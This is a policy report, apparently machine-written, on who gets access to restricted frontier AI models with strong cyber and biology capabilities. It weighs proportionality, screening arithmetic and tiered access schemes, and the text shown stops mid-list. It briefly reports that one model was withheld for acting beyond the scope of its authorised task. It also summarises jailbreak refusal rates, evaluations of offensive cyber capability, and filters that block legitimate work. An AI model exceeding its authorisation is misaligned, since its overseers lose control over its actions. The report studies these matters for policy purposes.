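# Access to Restricted Frontier AI Models for Independent Researchers and Small Firms

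## What restricted access is and who it leaves outside

Restricted access means that only approved users can use an AI model or some of its capabilities. This report concerns frontier models, which are general-purpose models at or near the highest capability available at the time. For some years a person with a payment card could use almost any of them. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading American developers, began to hold back models that are unusually good at finding software flaws or at biological research, and the US government soon began helping to decide which customers could have them. Both skills are dual-use, meaning they can be used for protection or harm. For example, a defender can repair a software flaw that an attacker could use to break in.

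Some restriction is easy to justify. According to NDTV's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber With 'Critical' Cybersecurity Rating*, OpenAI says that its GPT-6 Cyber model helped to develop working exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet, and that 588 of those flaws were previously unknown. These are the company's own figures, but even a tenth as many exploits would be dangerous to sell to unvetted buyers. It is harder to decide who should get access. A bank has a compliance department to fill in the forms and a name the developer already knows, while a person who spends their evenings maintaining free software the bank depends on may have neither.

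### How a hosted model stays under its developer's control

How much control a developer has over the use of its model depends largely on where the model runs. A trained model is a file of numbers, called weights. If the developer publishes the file, anyone with enough hardware can run the model and retrain it to remove the developer's restrictions. If the developer keeps the file on its own servers, users can only send text and get text back, either through a website or through an application programming interface (API), which lets other software send requests. The developer can then require a login, so that every request is tied to an account. It can also use a classifier, a separate program that flags forbidden subjects, to block requests before the model answers. It can keep logs and look for patterns over weeks, cap the number of requests, or close an account, and it can change any of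 these settings at any time.

*Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) sets out the theory of this arrangement. It defines structured access as a controlled interaction between an AI system and its user, meant to prevent harmful use and to stop the user from getting round the restrictions by altering or copying the system. An early example it gives is GPT-3, an OpenAI language model that approved users reached through an API. Its argument for hosting is that partly disclosing the design of a dual-use tool does not work, because the recipient either knows too little to use it or knows enough to use it for anything. Microsoft researchers tried partial disclosure with DialoGPT, a chatbot prone to offensive replies, by publishing the model without the last piece of code needed to produce text. Users either could not generate text or found substitute code online. A developer also cannot take a disclosure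 back, and recipients pass it on.

In 2019, according to *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analysis from the London defence think tank RUSI, OpenAI published its GPT-2 model in stages. Shevlane does not count this older precedent as structured access, because the smaller versions released first were worse at everything and anyone who downloaded one could modify it freely.

He also recognized the objection that hosting concentrates power in the developer. He replied that governments or independent bodies can set the rules of access, and that spreading a tool widely does not spread power evenly. When handcuffs become easy to buy, for example, police officers gain because they are the ones legally allowed to use them. The comparison suits surveillance software, which an employer can use on staff but staff cannot use on the employer. It suits a tool for finding flaws in code much less well, because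 anyone who maintains code can use one, and people without a security team may have the most to gain. His answer therefore depends largely on whether anyone other than the developer actually sets the rules.

In *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, Bucknall and Trager (2023) asked what outsiders need to study a hosted model. They reviewed published safety research and interviewed AI researchers. They found that prompting was enough for many evaluations, but that interpretability research, which tries to explain how a model arrives at its output, often required reading and altering the model's internals. Some researchers had dropped projects because they could not get suitable access. Bucknall and Trager proposed a "research API" that would offer, among other things, stable versions of a model, so that work on one could continue after the developer released the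 next. They were concerned that researchers could prompt GPT-4 but not look inside it. In 2026, an applicant may be unable even to prompt a restricted model.

### Three kinds of restriction

Developers restrict access in three ways that are easily confused. The first is to offer a model only to partners the developer has picked, as OpenAI did on 5 November 2026 when it released GPT-6 Cyber to a small group of vetted customers. The second is to sell a model to the public with some capabilities filtered out. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) explains that Claude Opus 5.5, which is sold this way, has safeguards that block most cyber work. The third is to loosen the filters for people whose identity and work the developer has checked. Through its Cyber Verification Program, Anthropic lets approved security staff use the same model with fewer blocks.

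Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) reports Anthropic's test of its filters on a benchmark of ten multi-stage cyber operations. Opus 5.5 attempted each operation five times. The public filters stopped all 50 attempts at the first prompt. The filters for Defense Access, the programme's lowest tier, interrupted 46 attempts, and the other four succeeded. Under Red Team Access, one tier up, the filters interrupted none, and the model completed 34 of the 50.

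Individuals can apply only for Defense Access, but the gap between four and 34 does not by itself show how much they lose by having no employer. The challenges resemble attacks, while Defense Access is for work such as investigating incidents, analysing malware and confirming flaws, so the filters could be expected to interfere. Still, the model was the same throughout, so which model a researcher has is a poor guide to what that researcher can do with it.

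Outsiders face a different obstacle in each case. If the developer chooses who gets access, they may have no way to apply. A filtered model is open to everyone, but its filters also block legitimate work. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that in August many defenders were running into high refusal rates across the frontier models. A model with looser filters helps only the people who can pass the check required to use it.

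### The restrictions of 2026 in order

OpenAI opened an access programme for cybersecurity work in February. In early April Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it judged too good at finding software flaws to put on general sale, and gave about 50 organisations access through a programme called Project Glasswing. Later that month OpenAI offered GPT-Rosalind, a model for the life sciences, only to selected "trusted" users.

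On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order that set up a voluntary federal review of the most advanced models before release. The same day Anthropic announced that it would widen Glasswing to roughly 200 organisations (Tolomia, 2026, *Anthropic is expanding its restricted cybersecurity AI program to roughly 200 partners*). It still kept Mythos Preview off general sale because, according to its *Expanding Project Glasswing*, neither Anthropic nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built safeguards robust enough to prevent misuse of the model's cyber capabilities.

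On 12 June, three days after Anthropic launched a new model, Fable 5, the US Commerce Secretary ordered the company to cut off every foreign national's access to Fable 5 and to Mythos 5, a related but more tightly restricted model. Anthropic suspended both models for all customers. A company can revoke access this way only if it hosts the model, because it cannot take back copies that people have downloaded.

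Two weeks later, on 26 June, the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a small group of defenders and infrastructure providers. OpenAI announced the same day that GPT-5.6 Sol would go only to customers the administration had approved, according to the Associated Press report *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (O'Brien, 2026). OpenAI added that it did not want such a process to become the long-term default and expected broader availability within weeks. In mid-July the administration was still dictating which companies could have new models, according to *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026). By 10 August OpenAI had its own scheme for GPT-5.6, with two tiers of approved defenders, described in *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (OpenAI, 2026).

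In September OpenAI began to release GPT-6 Astra, first to a limited set of organisations. Late that month it held back the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, and in November it released GPT-6.2 Astra. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that the delay occurred because GPT-6.1 was not good enough at staying within the scope and authorisation of its task. Checking customers more closely would not have fixed this fault in the model's behaviour. On 6 October Anthropic merged Glasswing and its verification programme into one three-tier scheme, and GPT-6 Cyber followed on 5 November. On 3 December the White House met six companies that had signed a voluntary safety accord and agreed dates with them for audits and board reviews. The milestones listed in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) concern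 oversight inside the companies and do not change who may use the models.

Access seems to widen within months for one generation of models and narrow again with the next. Anthropic's Mythos line was available to about 50 organisations in April, and in October individuals could apply for one tier. A month later, OpenAI started GPT-6 Cyber with a small group. These examples cover only two companies over ten months, too little to establish a general rule.

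### Who is outside

Unaffiliated researchers have trouble with application forms because they have no employer or university to vouch for them. "Independent" can also mean having no ties to the developer under study, and a professor at a rich university can be independent in that sense without having this trouble. Individual researchers may qualify for Anthropic's lowest tier if they have a record of reporting vulnerabilities, according to Help Net Security, so the tier suits established bug hunters but does little for beginners.

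Open-source maintainers, often unpaid, look after software that anyone may use and copy. In June Anthropic named the maintainers of critical open-source software as a priority for some later expansion of Glasswing. Meanwhile, OpenAI has sent Linux maintainers 304 critical findings with proposed patches, NDTV reports. These findings are useful, but the maintainers who receive them may not have access to the model, and they must either trust a stranger's patches or check them by hand.

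The June order was the clearest warning for researchers at foreign institutions. It covered foreign nationals both inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees, and RUSI concluded that Washington can cut allied users off from a frontier model overnight. Poor institutions face a less visible barrier, because even a university in an eligible country may lack the security controls that a developer requires. When OpenAI restricted GPT-Rosalind, the Digital Rights Foundation, a Pakistani advocacy group, asked in *Restricted Access to Advanced AI Models Raises Governance and Equity Concerns* (2026) who defines a "legitimate" user, particularly for researchers outside Western institutions. The foundation was raising a concern and did not count refusals.

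For access purposes, small firms are companies without their own compliance, security and government-relations staff. Larger competitors employ people to learn what officials want. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* described a place among the government's "trusted partners" as perhaps one of the most sought-after in corporate America. Stan (2026) wrote in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that the companies that had read the unpublished federal review rules were the big ones.

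The groups overlap. A two-person security company in Lagos that maintains an open-source library belongs to three of them.

### Why the scarcity may last

In *Cut Off*, the AI policy writer Anton Leicht argues that restricted access will last even if safeguards improve. He predicts that access to frontier AI will become scarce and selective, and only some of his reasons concern safety. The essay dates from the months after Mythos Preview, when the US government had plans to act but had not settled on any.

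Misuse is the familiar reason for restricting access. A developer gives a dangerous model first to defenders, then to customers it trusts, and to everybody only when the model is no longer the best. But developers also fear copying. In distillation, a competitor trains its own model on the outputs of a stronger one, and Leicht points to reports that developers six to nine months behind the frontier, such as DeepSeek in China, owe part of their success to it. Distillation on that scale needs nearly unrestricted API access. A company that must earn back its research costs before competitors copy its model therefore has a commercial reason to check identities and tighten default access, even when the customer is innocent. Shevlane was already listing query quotas as a defence against copying in 2022.

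Scarce computing power also limits access. A software company can sell one more licence at almost no cost, but every additional user of a frontier model takes up chips that are already in short supply. Leicht grants that models keep getting cheaper to run at a fixed level of capability. A model as good as Mythos may cost very little next year, but he argues that the successor to Mythos will not be cheaper than Mythos was. Falling prices for less capable models don't help someone who needs the best one available, such as a defender racing an attacker.

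His last cause is the state, since officials who oversee access for security reasons can use that oversight for other purposes. An intelligence agency might prefer to keep certain flaws unrepaired, and a president might threaten an ally's access in a trade dispute. Together, these pressures produce a queue, with American security agencies at the front, followed by trusted US firms and then customers who have passed heavy identity checks. Start-ups and ordinary users might never get direct API access, and would have to make do with chatbots and coding tools that others have built on the models.

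Later events support Leicht most clearly on the role of the state: the executive order, the June suspension and the approved-customer list for GPT-5.6. The October tiers fit his account less well, since an individual on a paid plan can now apply to use Mythos models directly. The shortage of chips also seems a weak reason for shutting out individuals, because a researcher who tests one library uses very little computing power compared with a bank that scans everything it owns. Shortage explains high prices and usage caps, but it explains refusing a small customer who is willing to pay only if one adds a point Leicht makes about new markets, that each new kind of customer brings its own compliance costs. These costs are no lower for small customers, so the smallest look least profitable.

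The right remedy depends on which of these causes is at work. Better vetting would help a lot against misuse, somewhat against distillation, and not at all with a shortage of chips. Leicht wants stronger defences against the obvious attacks, technical fixes for distillation, many more data centres, and deals in which allied countries host such centres in return for guaranteed access. These remedies are meant for industries and states. They might eventually benefit a researcher with no institution behind her, but they don't address how her own application should be handled.

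### What counts as a protected pathway

A protected pathway is a route to restricted capability that people and small firms can use in practice, with published criteria, reasons for refusal, appeal and continuity. A scheme that is open to individuals on paper but requires an audit certificate that only companies hold does not qualify. Published criteria let applicants judge beforehand whether they are eligible, and let others check whether decisions follow the criteria. Applicants who are refused can use the reasons to correct a mistake, and can appeal to have the decision reviewed. Continuity means that access does not end partway through a project without cause or notice, though a developer may still cut off a user who, for example, attacks a hospital.

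Anthropic's verification programme has some of these features. *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) sets out who may apply for which tier and gives a two-day target for decisions on Defense Access. Rejected applicants may reapply after seven days, which is useful but not the same as an appeal.

Several other arrangements resemble protected pathways but serve different purposes. In a partner programme, the developer chooses who takes part. OpenAI invites security companies to fill in an interest form for its Daybreak partner programme and contacts them if it finds their workflows a good fit, so a firm that hears nothing has no decision to contest. Research credits pay for use. In *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*, Anthropic promised $35 million in credits to organisations that work on the security of open-source software. That money could be decisive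 for a poorly funded project, but a credit by itself lowers the bill without changing the filters.

An evaluation contract, usually a paid one, can give much deeper access than any pathway. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reported that in November OpenAI announced agreements with four outside evaluators, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, under which it may show them source code, training data and copies of models saved partway through training. But OpenAI selected the four, and each has a defined task, so other groups with their own questions gain only the published results. A safe harbour is a promise not to sue or suspend people who do good-faith research within stated rules. It protects researchers who already have access but doesn't give access to anyone else.

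Open weights are model files that anyone may download without applying for access. No one can refuse users or cut them off, so open weights offer better continuity than any access pathway could. But they also remove every control that hosting provides, for careful and malicious users alike. RUSI judges that some open models are now closing in on frontier systems in cyber benchmarks, while closed models keep an advantage in the most demanding exploitation work. A researcher whom the developers turn away can therefore do a good deal with open weights, but they will be weakest on the tasks for which she needed permission.

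## Proportionality: when a control fits the risk

Proportionality is a legal standard for deciding whether a restriction goes further than its purpose justifies. Courts in Germany, Canada, the United Kingdom and many other countries use it to review limits that a state places on people's rights. The usual version has four tests. The restriction must have a legitimate aim. It must be suitable, meaning that it helps to achieve that aim. It must be necessary, meaning that no milder measure would achieve about as much. It must also pass a test of balance, meaning that its benefits outweigh the harm it does to the people it restricts. A restriction has to pass all four tests, so one that doesn't help to achieve its aim is disproportionate even if it does little harm.

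A private company is mostly free to choose its customers, and proportionality tests do not bind OpenAI or Anthropic as they bind a state. The tests are still useful because disputes about access tend to treat separate questions as one. If a model is dangerous, its developer has a legitimate reason to restrict it, but may still choose a restriction that doesn't work or refuse the wrong people.

### The tests applied to an access rule

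Suppose a developer lets only approved users write exploits, which are programs that use a software flaw to break into a system. Preventing serious cyber attacks is a legitimate aim, but as Leicht points out, a company may also want to prevent copying or save scarce chips. Each aim justifies only the rules that serve it. Asking applicants for a record of reporting software flaws may help keep attackers out, but it doesn't save chips. A developer that gives preventing misuse as its reason for a rule should be able to justify the rule on that basis alone.

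Whether a control fits depends on the source of the risk. In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI identified two ways GPT-6 Astra could cause severe cyber harm. A malicious person could use the model, or the model could take actions that nobody had authorised. Approving customers helps with malicious users but does almost nothing about unauthorised actions, the fault that kept GPT-6.1 Astra off the market.

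Whether a control is necessary is harder to judge, and the answer can change within months. In June Anthropic was still withholding Mythos Preview because it lacked adequate safeguards. On 3 September OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra much more widely, although OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes it as the company's first model to reach the top level of its cyber risk scale. OpenAI relied on refusals, filters and monitoring. In its own tests with jailbreaks (prompts written to get round a model's safety training), Astra refused 91.5% of disallowed cyber requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also trained Astra to refuse a wider range of requests from accounts it considers high risk.

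If these safeguards work as well as OpenAI believes, withholding a whole model from the public is stricter than necessary. That is far from certain, because the model did not refuse the other 8.5% of the test requests, so classifiers and monitoring would have to stop them, and because OpenAI was evaluating its own product.

A filtered model is a severe restriction for a defender confirming a security flaw, but only a mild one for someone writing a sales report. OpenAI warned that Astra's safeguards would at first cause more friction than it ultimately intends, and that they could interrupt legitimate work, including some with no obvious connection to security. Defenders need looser filters, which a developer probably can't offer safely without some check on who is asking. For defenders, the question of necessity is therefore how strict that check has to be.

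Judging whether a control is proportionate requires estimating how much harm it prevents and how much it causes. People often overstate the harm prevented by citing the danger posed by the model rather than the danger posed by the applicant.

### Total risk and the risk from one more user

The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American think tank, studied how wider access changes the dangers of AI models. IST's *How Does Access Impact Risk?* concludes that the risk of malicious use rises as access increases. This is a statement about total risk, the harm to expect from everyone who can use a model. It is surely right, but it would be true of almost any dual-use tool, and it cannot settle an individual application. Marginal risk, the amount that one more approved user adds, is what matters there. It can be written as

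marginal risk = p × (H₁ − H₀)

Refusing an applicant passes the balance test only if p(H₁ − H₀) is larger than the good the applicant would have done with access. Here p is the chance that the applicant will misuse the access or lose the account to somebody who will. H₁ is the harm that the misuser would do with the model, and H₀ is the harm the same person would do without it, using whatever else is available.

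A developer that assesses applicants one at a time could admit everybody, because each may add very little risk. If it admits 10,000 people who each have a 1 in 500 chance of being malicious, it should expect to admit 20 attackers. An access rule therefore has to account for the total risk from everyone who gets access, including employees of approved companies, since a single company may give access to thousands of them.

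Recent attacks give some idea of H₀. IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears* reports that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026. According to the NCSC, the attacks had become faster, more persistent and cheaper, but the weaknesses they exploited were not new, and the AI tools gave the attackers no capabilities that ordinary attackers lacked. This fits the NCSC's wider forecast in *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) that AI is highly likely to make hostile actors faster and more efficient but unlikely to change their goals.

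I think AI adds more than a little to the danger, even on the NCSC's own account, because someone who attacks a thousand systems does more damage than someone with the same skills who attacks ten. But attackers were evidently doing this with tools they already had. Denying an honest defender a better tool does not reduce those attacks, and may leave the weaknesses unrepaired for longer.

### The evidence for strict control

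The strongest evidence for strict control comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models. AISI builds cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where a model can attempt an attack without harming anyone. One range, "The Last Ones", simulates a 32-step attack on a corporate network, from exploring the network to taking full control of it. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it.

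In April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the range, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. It completed an average of 22 steps across all ten attempts, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. It also solved 73% of AISI's expert-level hacking exercises, a level no model could complete before April 2025.

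By May AISI had tested a later checkpoint, or saved version, of the same model. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that it finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts. With only ten attempts for each version, chance could account for much of the difference between them. But the later version also finished a second range, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10 attempts, which no model had done before. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts, so one company's caution could no longer contain the capability.

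AISI also tracks the length of cyber tasks that models can complete reliably, measured by how long a human expert would take. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, and both Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded that trend. The estimates are uncertain, partly because only six of the tasks take an expert eight hours or more.

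On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out "Critical" capability in Astra. It confirmed the designation on 1 September. Under OpenAI's rules, a model is Critical in cyber if it can either find unknown flaws and turn them into working exploits in many well-protected, real-world critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a general goal. In tests with human experts, OpenAI found that Astra could build an attack that broke out of a hardened browser and ran commands on the computer when someone opened a web file. It also combined several flaws in a hardened operating system to turn an ordinary user's account into one with full control.

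Irregular's outside evaluation, *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, partly supports OpenAI's findings. Irregular found that Astra could consistently exploit high-impact flaws across a range of targets, and judged that it could pose a meaningful risk to real systems. It did not observe successful attacks on fully hardened targets. This does not contradict OpenAI's results, because the two evaluations used different targets, but the Critical label remains OpenAI's judgement under its own framework.

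AISI then tested the Astra models on a much harder network. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026), published on 1 December, describes a range with stronger security controls than The Last Ones and no deliberately planted way in. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that ran to completion. GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it. The median successful run by GPT-6.2 Astra cost $168. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had predicted no model released in 2026 would succeed.

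These results make a serious case for restricting access. At $168 a run, one malicious customer could attack hundreds of networks, and the victims would be hospitals and councils that had no say in who received access. Wrongly refusing an applicant is easier to correct than wrongly admitting one, because a developer can't recall stolen records or an exploit that has spread. Testers have underestimated how quickly the models would improve, so a developer that waits for proof of harm before restricting a model will probably act too late. The absence of a disaster so far is also weak evidence of safety, because the models capable of causing one are only months old.

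The tests have limits, most of which AISI set out itself. The Last Ones had no active defenders, and models faced no penalty for setting off alarms. Zero Energy had automated protection on its machines but no security team. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) also reports that AISI had turned off a Windows protection for login credentials, and that a misconfigured router let the models reach internal services they should have had to break into first. In Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, the NCSC's Peter Haigh cautioned that the results do not prove that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation. But he thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some British company networks on their own.

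AISI also disabled the Astra models' safeguards, so the results are weak evidence of what a member of the public could do with the filtered product. They are more relevant to approved users. For example, an attacker who obtained Anthropic's Red Team Access would face very little filtering, judging by the company's own test.

These tests show that H₁ is large, which justifies some check on people who want looser filters. They do not measure p or show how many applicants are malicious, which ones are, or whether an attacker is more likely to apply as an individual or through a company. They are therefore not a basis for deciding who should pass the check.

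### What a biology trial found about novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial, run in a working laboratory, that directly measured how much AI helps people with little training on tasks relevant to biological risk. The trial assigned 77 people to use the internet and the best language models of mid-2025, and 76 to use the internet alone. Most participants were undergraduates with very little laboratory experience. Over eight weeks, they worked on five tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. They were given goals but no instructions, and had to work out which materials they needed. The models ran without safety classifiers, so the trial measured how much they could help when no filter blocked their answers.

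The main measure was whether a participant completed all three central tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five without it (6.6%). This difference is far too small to suggest that AI made people worse. The trial also does not show that AI is useless, because with only nine successes in total it could easily have missed a real effect.

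Hong and colleagues therefore looked at smaller signs of progress. In the group with AI, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, against 55.3% in the group without it, a difference just short of statistical significance. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of 22 intermediate steps. Pooling all five tasks, the researchers estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74, which would mean AI lowered the chance, to 2.62. The models often gave wrong DNA sequences, and both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource.

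The trial measured something close to H₁ − H₀ for novices. It suggests that the difference was modest with the models of mid-2025, so a rule that treated every untrained user of those models as a potential maker of viruses would have been hard to justify. The finding does not apply to the much more capable models of late 2026, or to cyber attacks, which do not require manual skill in a laboratory.

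The trial is also weak evidence about who should be admitted to a specialised biology model, because it did not include trained scientists, who are the most likely applicants. If a model mainly helps people who already know how to handle cells, a malicious expert with excellent credentials would be more dangerous than a curious amateur. The researchers found no sign that earlier experience changed the benefit of AI, but all the participants were novices whose experience differed only slightly.

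### Why restrictions should expire

The value of H₀ rises as other models improve. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, estimated how long it takes for a capability found only in hosted models to appear in one that anyone can download. On short cyber tasks, the open-weight GLM-5.2, released in June, performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 from February. On the longer cyber ranges, it matched Claude Opus 4.5 from the previous November. AISI concluded that the leading open models trailed by four to seven months, compared with six to ten through most of 2025. A long run on a cyber range also cost less with GLM-5.2, at an estimated $46 compared with about $85 for either Claude model.

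Once an open model matches a restricted one, an attacker the developer turned away can download the open model and remove its safeguards. The restriction then prevents much less harm but still burdens honest applicants. It may no longer be suitable, and its balance of benefits and burdens will almost certainly be worse, even though neither the restricted model nor the applicants have changed.

A restriction should therefore carry an expiry date. The developer would announce that date and could renew the restriction only by publishing current reasons. GPT-6 Astra came out on 3 September 2026, so a lag of four to seven months would put a comparable open model between early January and early April 2027. Help Net Security reports that in December the NCSC expected open models with similar cyber capabilities to become available during 2027. A first review in January would be reasonable on either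 estimate.

The date should require a decision rather than release the model automatically, because the lag is an average of past experience and big advances may take longer to copy. AISI warned that its estimate did not predict when open models would match the jump made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. For example, The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that Kimi K3, a Chinese model from July, outperformed GLM-5.2 and set a new standard for open-weight models. Yet UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint study with the American government's testing centre, placed it significantly below the most recent frontier models. A developer that had lifted its restrictions based on the date alone might have done so too early. If a good open model arrives early, the review should take place at once.

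Even then, one can reasonably argue for keeping a restriction, because a developer may not want its own product to help with a crime, whatever else the criminal could have used. But that aim is different from preventing the crime, and the developer can usually pursue it by milder means, such as keeping logs and closing the accounts of people who break the rules.

The lag also affects who should have access before the restriction expires. AISI describes it as preparation time, in which defenders with access to the best closed models can act before similar capabilities spread without safeguards. This is the best argument for temporarily restricting a cyber model, but it works only if the people who have to make the repairs get access quickly. If the maintainer of a widely used library spends the six months waiting for approval, the restriction has delayed her along with the attackers, who can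 soon use an open model.

The same timetable doesn't apply to biology. AISI tested only cyber capabilities and warned against drawing conclusions about other capabilities. Vaccines and laboratory controls also take longer to prepare than software patches, so a biological restriction might deserve a longer term, though it would still need an end date and evidence specific to biology.

### The arithmetic of screening

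Even a good check refuses many honest people when attackers are rare. Suppose 10,000 people apply for access, 20 of them are malicious, and the developer's check stops 90% of the malicious applicants but wrongly refuses 10% of the rest.

The check stops 18 attackers and lets two through. It also refuses 998 of the 9,980 legitimate applicants, so fewer than 2% of the people it refuses are malicious.

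The check can still be reasonable. Let H be the extra harm expected from one malicious user, which corresponds to H₁ − H₀, and let c be the value lost when the developer refuses one legitimate user. Ignoring the cost of running it, the check is better than admitting everyone when 18H is greater than 998c, or when H is more than about 55 times c. If a legitimate user would have produced $20,000 worth of useful work, H must exceed about $1.1 million.

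A single very large possible harm easily exceeds that. Suppose each malicious user has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $10 billion of damage. The expected harm is $10 million per malicious user, so stopping 18 of them is worth $180 million, while the 998 wrongful refusals cost about $20 million. The benefit is nine times the cost, which supports the strict position, even though the check refuses 55 honest people for every attacker it stops and the disaster would probably not have happened without it.

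The check still lets two attackers through. If each represents more than about $90 million of expected harm, the developer does better to refuse everyone, which is the argument for withholding a model altogether.

Graded permissions make complete refusal less likely to be the best choice. Suppose the developer also has a filtered version that gives a legitimate user 70% of the value and reduces the harm from a malicious user by 95%. The table shows the value of legitimate work minus expected harm, in millions of dollars, under five policies. All figures are invented.

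| Policy | H = $0.5 million | H = $10 million | H = $100 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full access for everyone | 189.6 | −0.4 | −1,800.4 |
| Full access for those who pass the check, nothing for the rest | 178.6 | 159.6 | −20.4 |
| Full access for those who pass, filtered access for the rest | 192.2 | 164.6 | −96.4 |
| Filtered access for those who pass, nothing for the rest | 125.7 | 124.7 | 115.7 |
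| No access for anyone | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When the expected harm is $10 million, the best policy is to give refused applicants the filtered version. They recover most of what they lost, and the 18 attackers among them can do little with it. When the harm is $100 million, full access is too dangerous even for applicants who passed the check, but giving them filtered access is still much better than closing the programme. The left-hand column could represent the same dangerous model once a good open-weight equivalent exists. Attackers then gain little from the developer's version, and a check that refuses people outright is worse than no check.

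The results depend on assumptions, some of which favour the check. If attackers learn that the developer trusts a certain kind of applicant, they will imitate one or steal an approved account, and the 90% figure will fall. Wrongful refusals are also unlikely to be spread evenly, because a check based on documents will fail people who lack them. The dollar value of a rare disaster is only a rough guess. That uncertainty affects both sides, though, and a developer that cites a huge possible harm should at least explain how likely it thinks that harm is.

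The developer's incentives also favor refusal. An attack by an approved customer would be front-page news naming the company, while the company loses only some sales from 998 wrongful refusals and the applicants bear most of the loss. A developer acting in its own interest will therefore refuse more people than the calculation justifies.

### Does the top tier have to be for organisations?

In *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, Toh and Jain (2026) propose a general scheme, based on proportionality, for deciding who may use which AI systems. Their main principle is that access should become narrower and more conditional as a system's capability, autonomy and potential for harm increase, and should depend on how safe the system has proved to be. They want regulators or independent bodies, rather than developers, to run the scheme.

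The scheme has three tiers. AI for Learning consists of deliberately limited systems for education, which anyone may download and use anonymously. AI for Exploration covers research and development with more capable systems, and users may have to register, prove their identity and accept monitoring. Full-Scale Frontier AI consists of the most capable systems, which developers must not release as open weights. A table in the paper reserves this tier for "vetted organizations and purposes", with full logging and accountability through contracts and institutions.

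Four axes determine where a system belongs:

- Capability, which regulators can estimate from the computing power used in training, from benchmarks and, above all, from tests of dangerous abilities.
- Autonomy, on a scale from 0, for a system that only answers prompts, to 4, for one that can acquire resources or change how it runs.
- The consequences of failure in the field where people use the system, such as biological design or finance.
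- Declared use and demonstrated safety.

A system goes into the highest tier that any one axis indicates. GPT-6 Astra would surely be in the top tier on capability alone.

Putting Astra there could restrict some users more than necessary. OpenAI released the model widely with its most dangerous functions filtered, but under the highest-axis rule a good safety record cannot move a system down a tier. If regulators classify the underlying model, a novelist would need the same vetting as a penetration tester. They could avoid this by treating the filtered and unfiltered versions as separate systems. Toh and Jain do not say which approach they intend.

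They also express the scheme mathematically. Let X be the breadth of access, from 0 for nobody to 1 for unrestricted anonymous downloading. The permitted breadth is the largest X for which

R(C, A, D, K) ≤ R_max

The expected risk R depends on capability C, autonomy A, the consequences of failure D and the strength of control K. The regulator sets the limit R_max. Control includes identity checks, logs, the power to revoke access and the ability to repair the system, and it weakens as access widens.

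This formula sets a ceiling on total risk, which is less than proportionality requires. It omits the good that refused applicants would have done, so it cannot be used for the balance test. It also omits what attackers can get elsewhere, so the permitted breadth of access to the hosted model would stay the same even if somebody published an equally capable open-weight model. An expiry date would have to be set separately.

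The restriction to organisations also has to come from outside the scheme. X measures how broad access is, not who has it, so 200 banks and 200 individuals could produce the same value. The elements of control do not require an organisation either, since a developer can check a person's identity, record her requests and close her account just as it can with a company. Toh and Jain mention structured access for "vetted researchers and auditors" when they discuss the scheme's limitations, and they want every use of a frontier system to be traceable to an accountable party, which can be an individual.

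So the principle supports vetting at the top tier, but restricting that tier to organisations is an added assumption. It could be reasonable, since a company may have money to pay damages, colleagues who notice misuse and a security team that protects the account. But the restriction is justified only if belonging to an organisation reduces risk by more than any check a developer could carry out on an individual. This is an empirical claim, and Toh and Jain offer no evidence for it.

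## Affiliation as a test of trust

An affiliation requirement is a rule that only members of a recognised organisation may apply for access. Developers rarely defend such rules at length, but the terms they set for customers suggest an argument with five premises:

1. A developer can hold an institution liable for what its members do.
2. Institutions supervise dangerous work.
3. Institutions secure the computers and accounts that their members use.
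4. Institutions can discipline members who break the rules.
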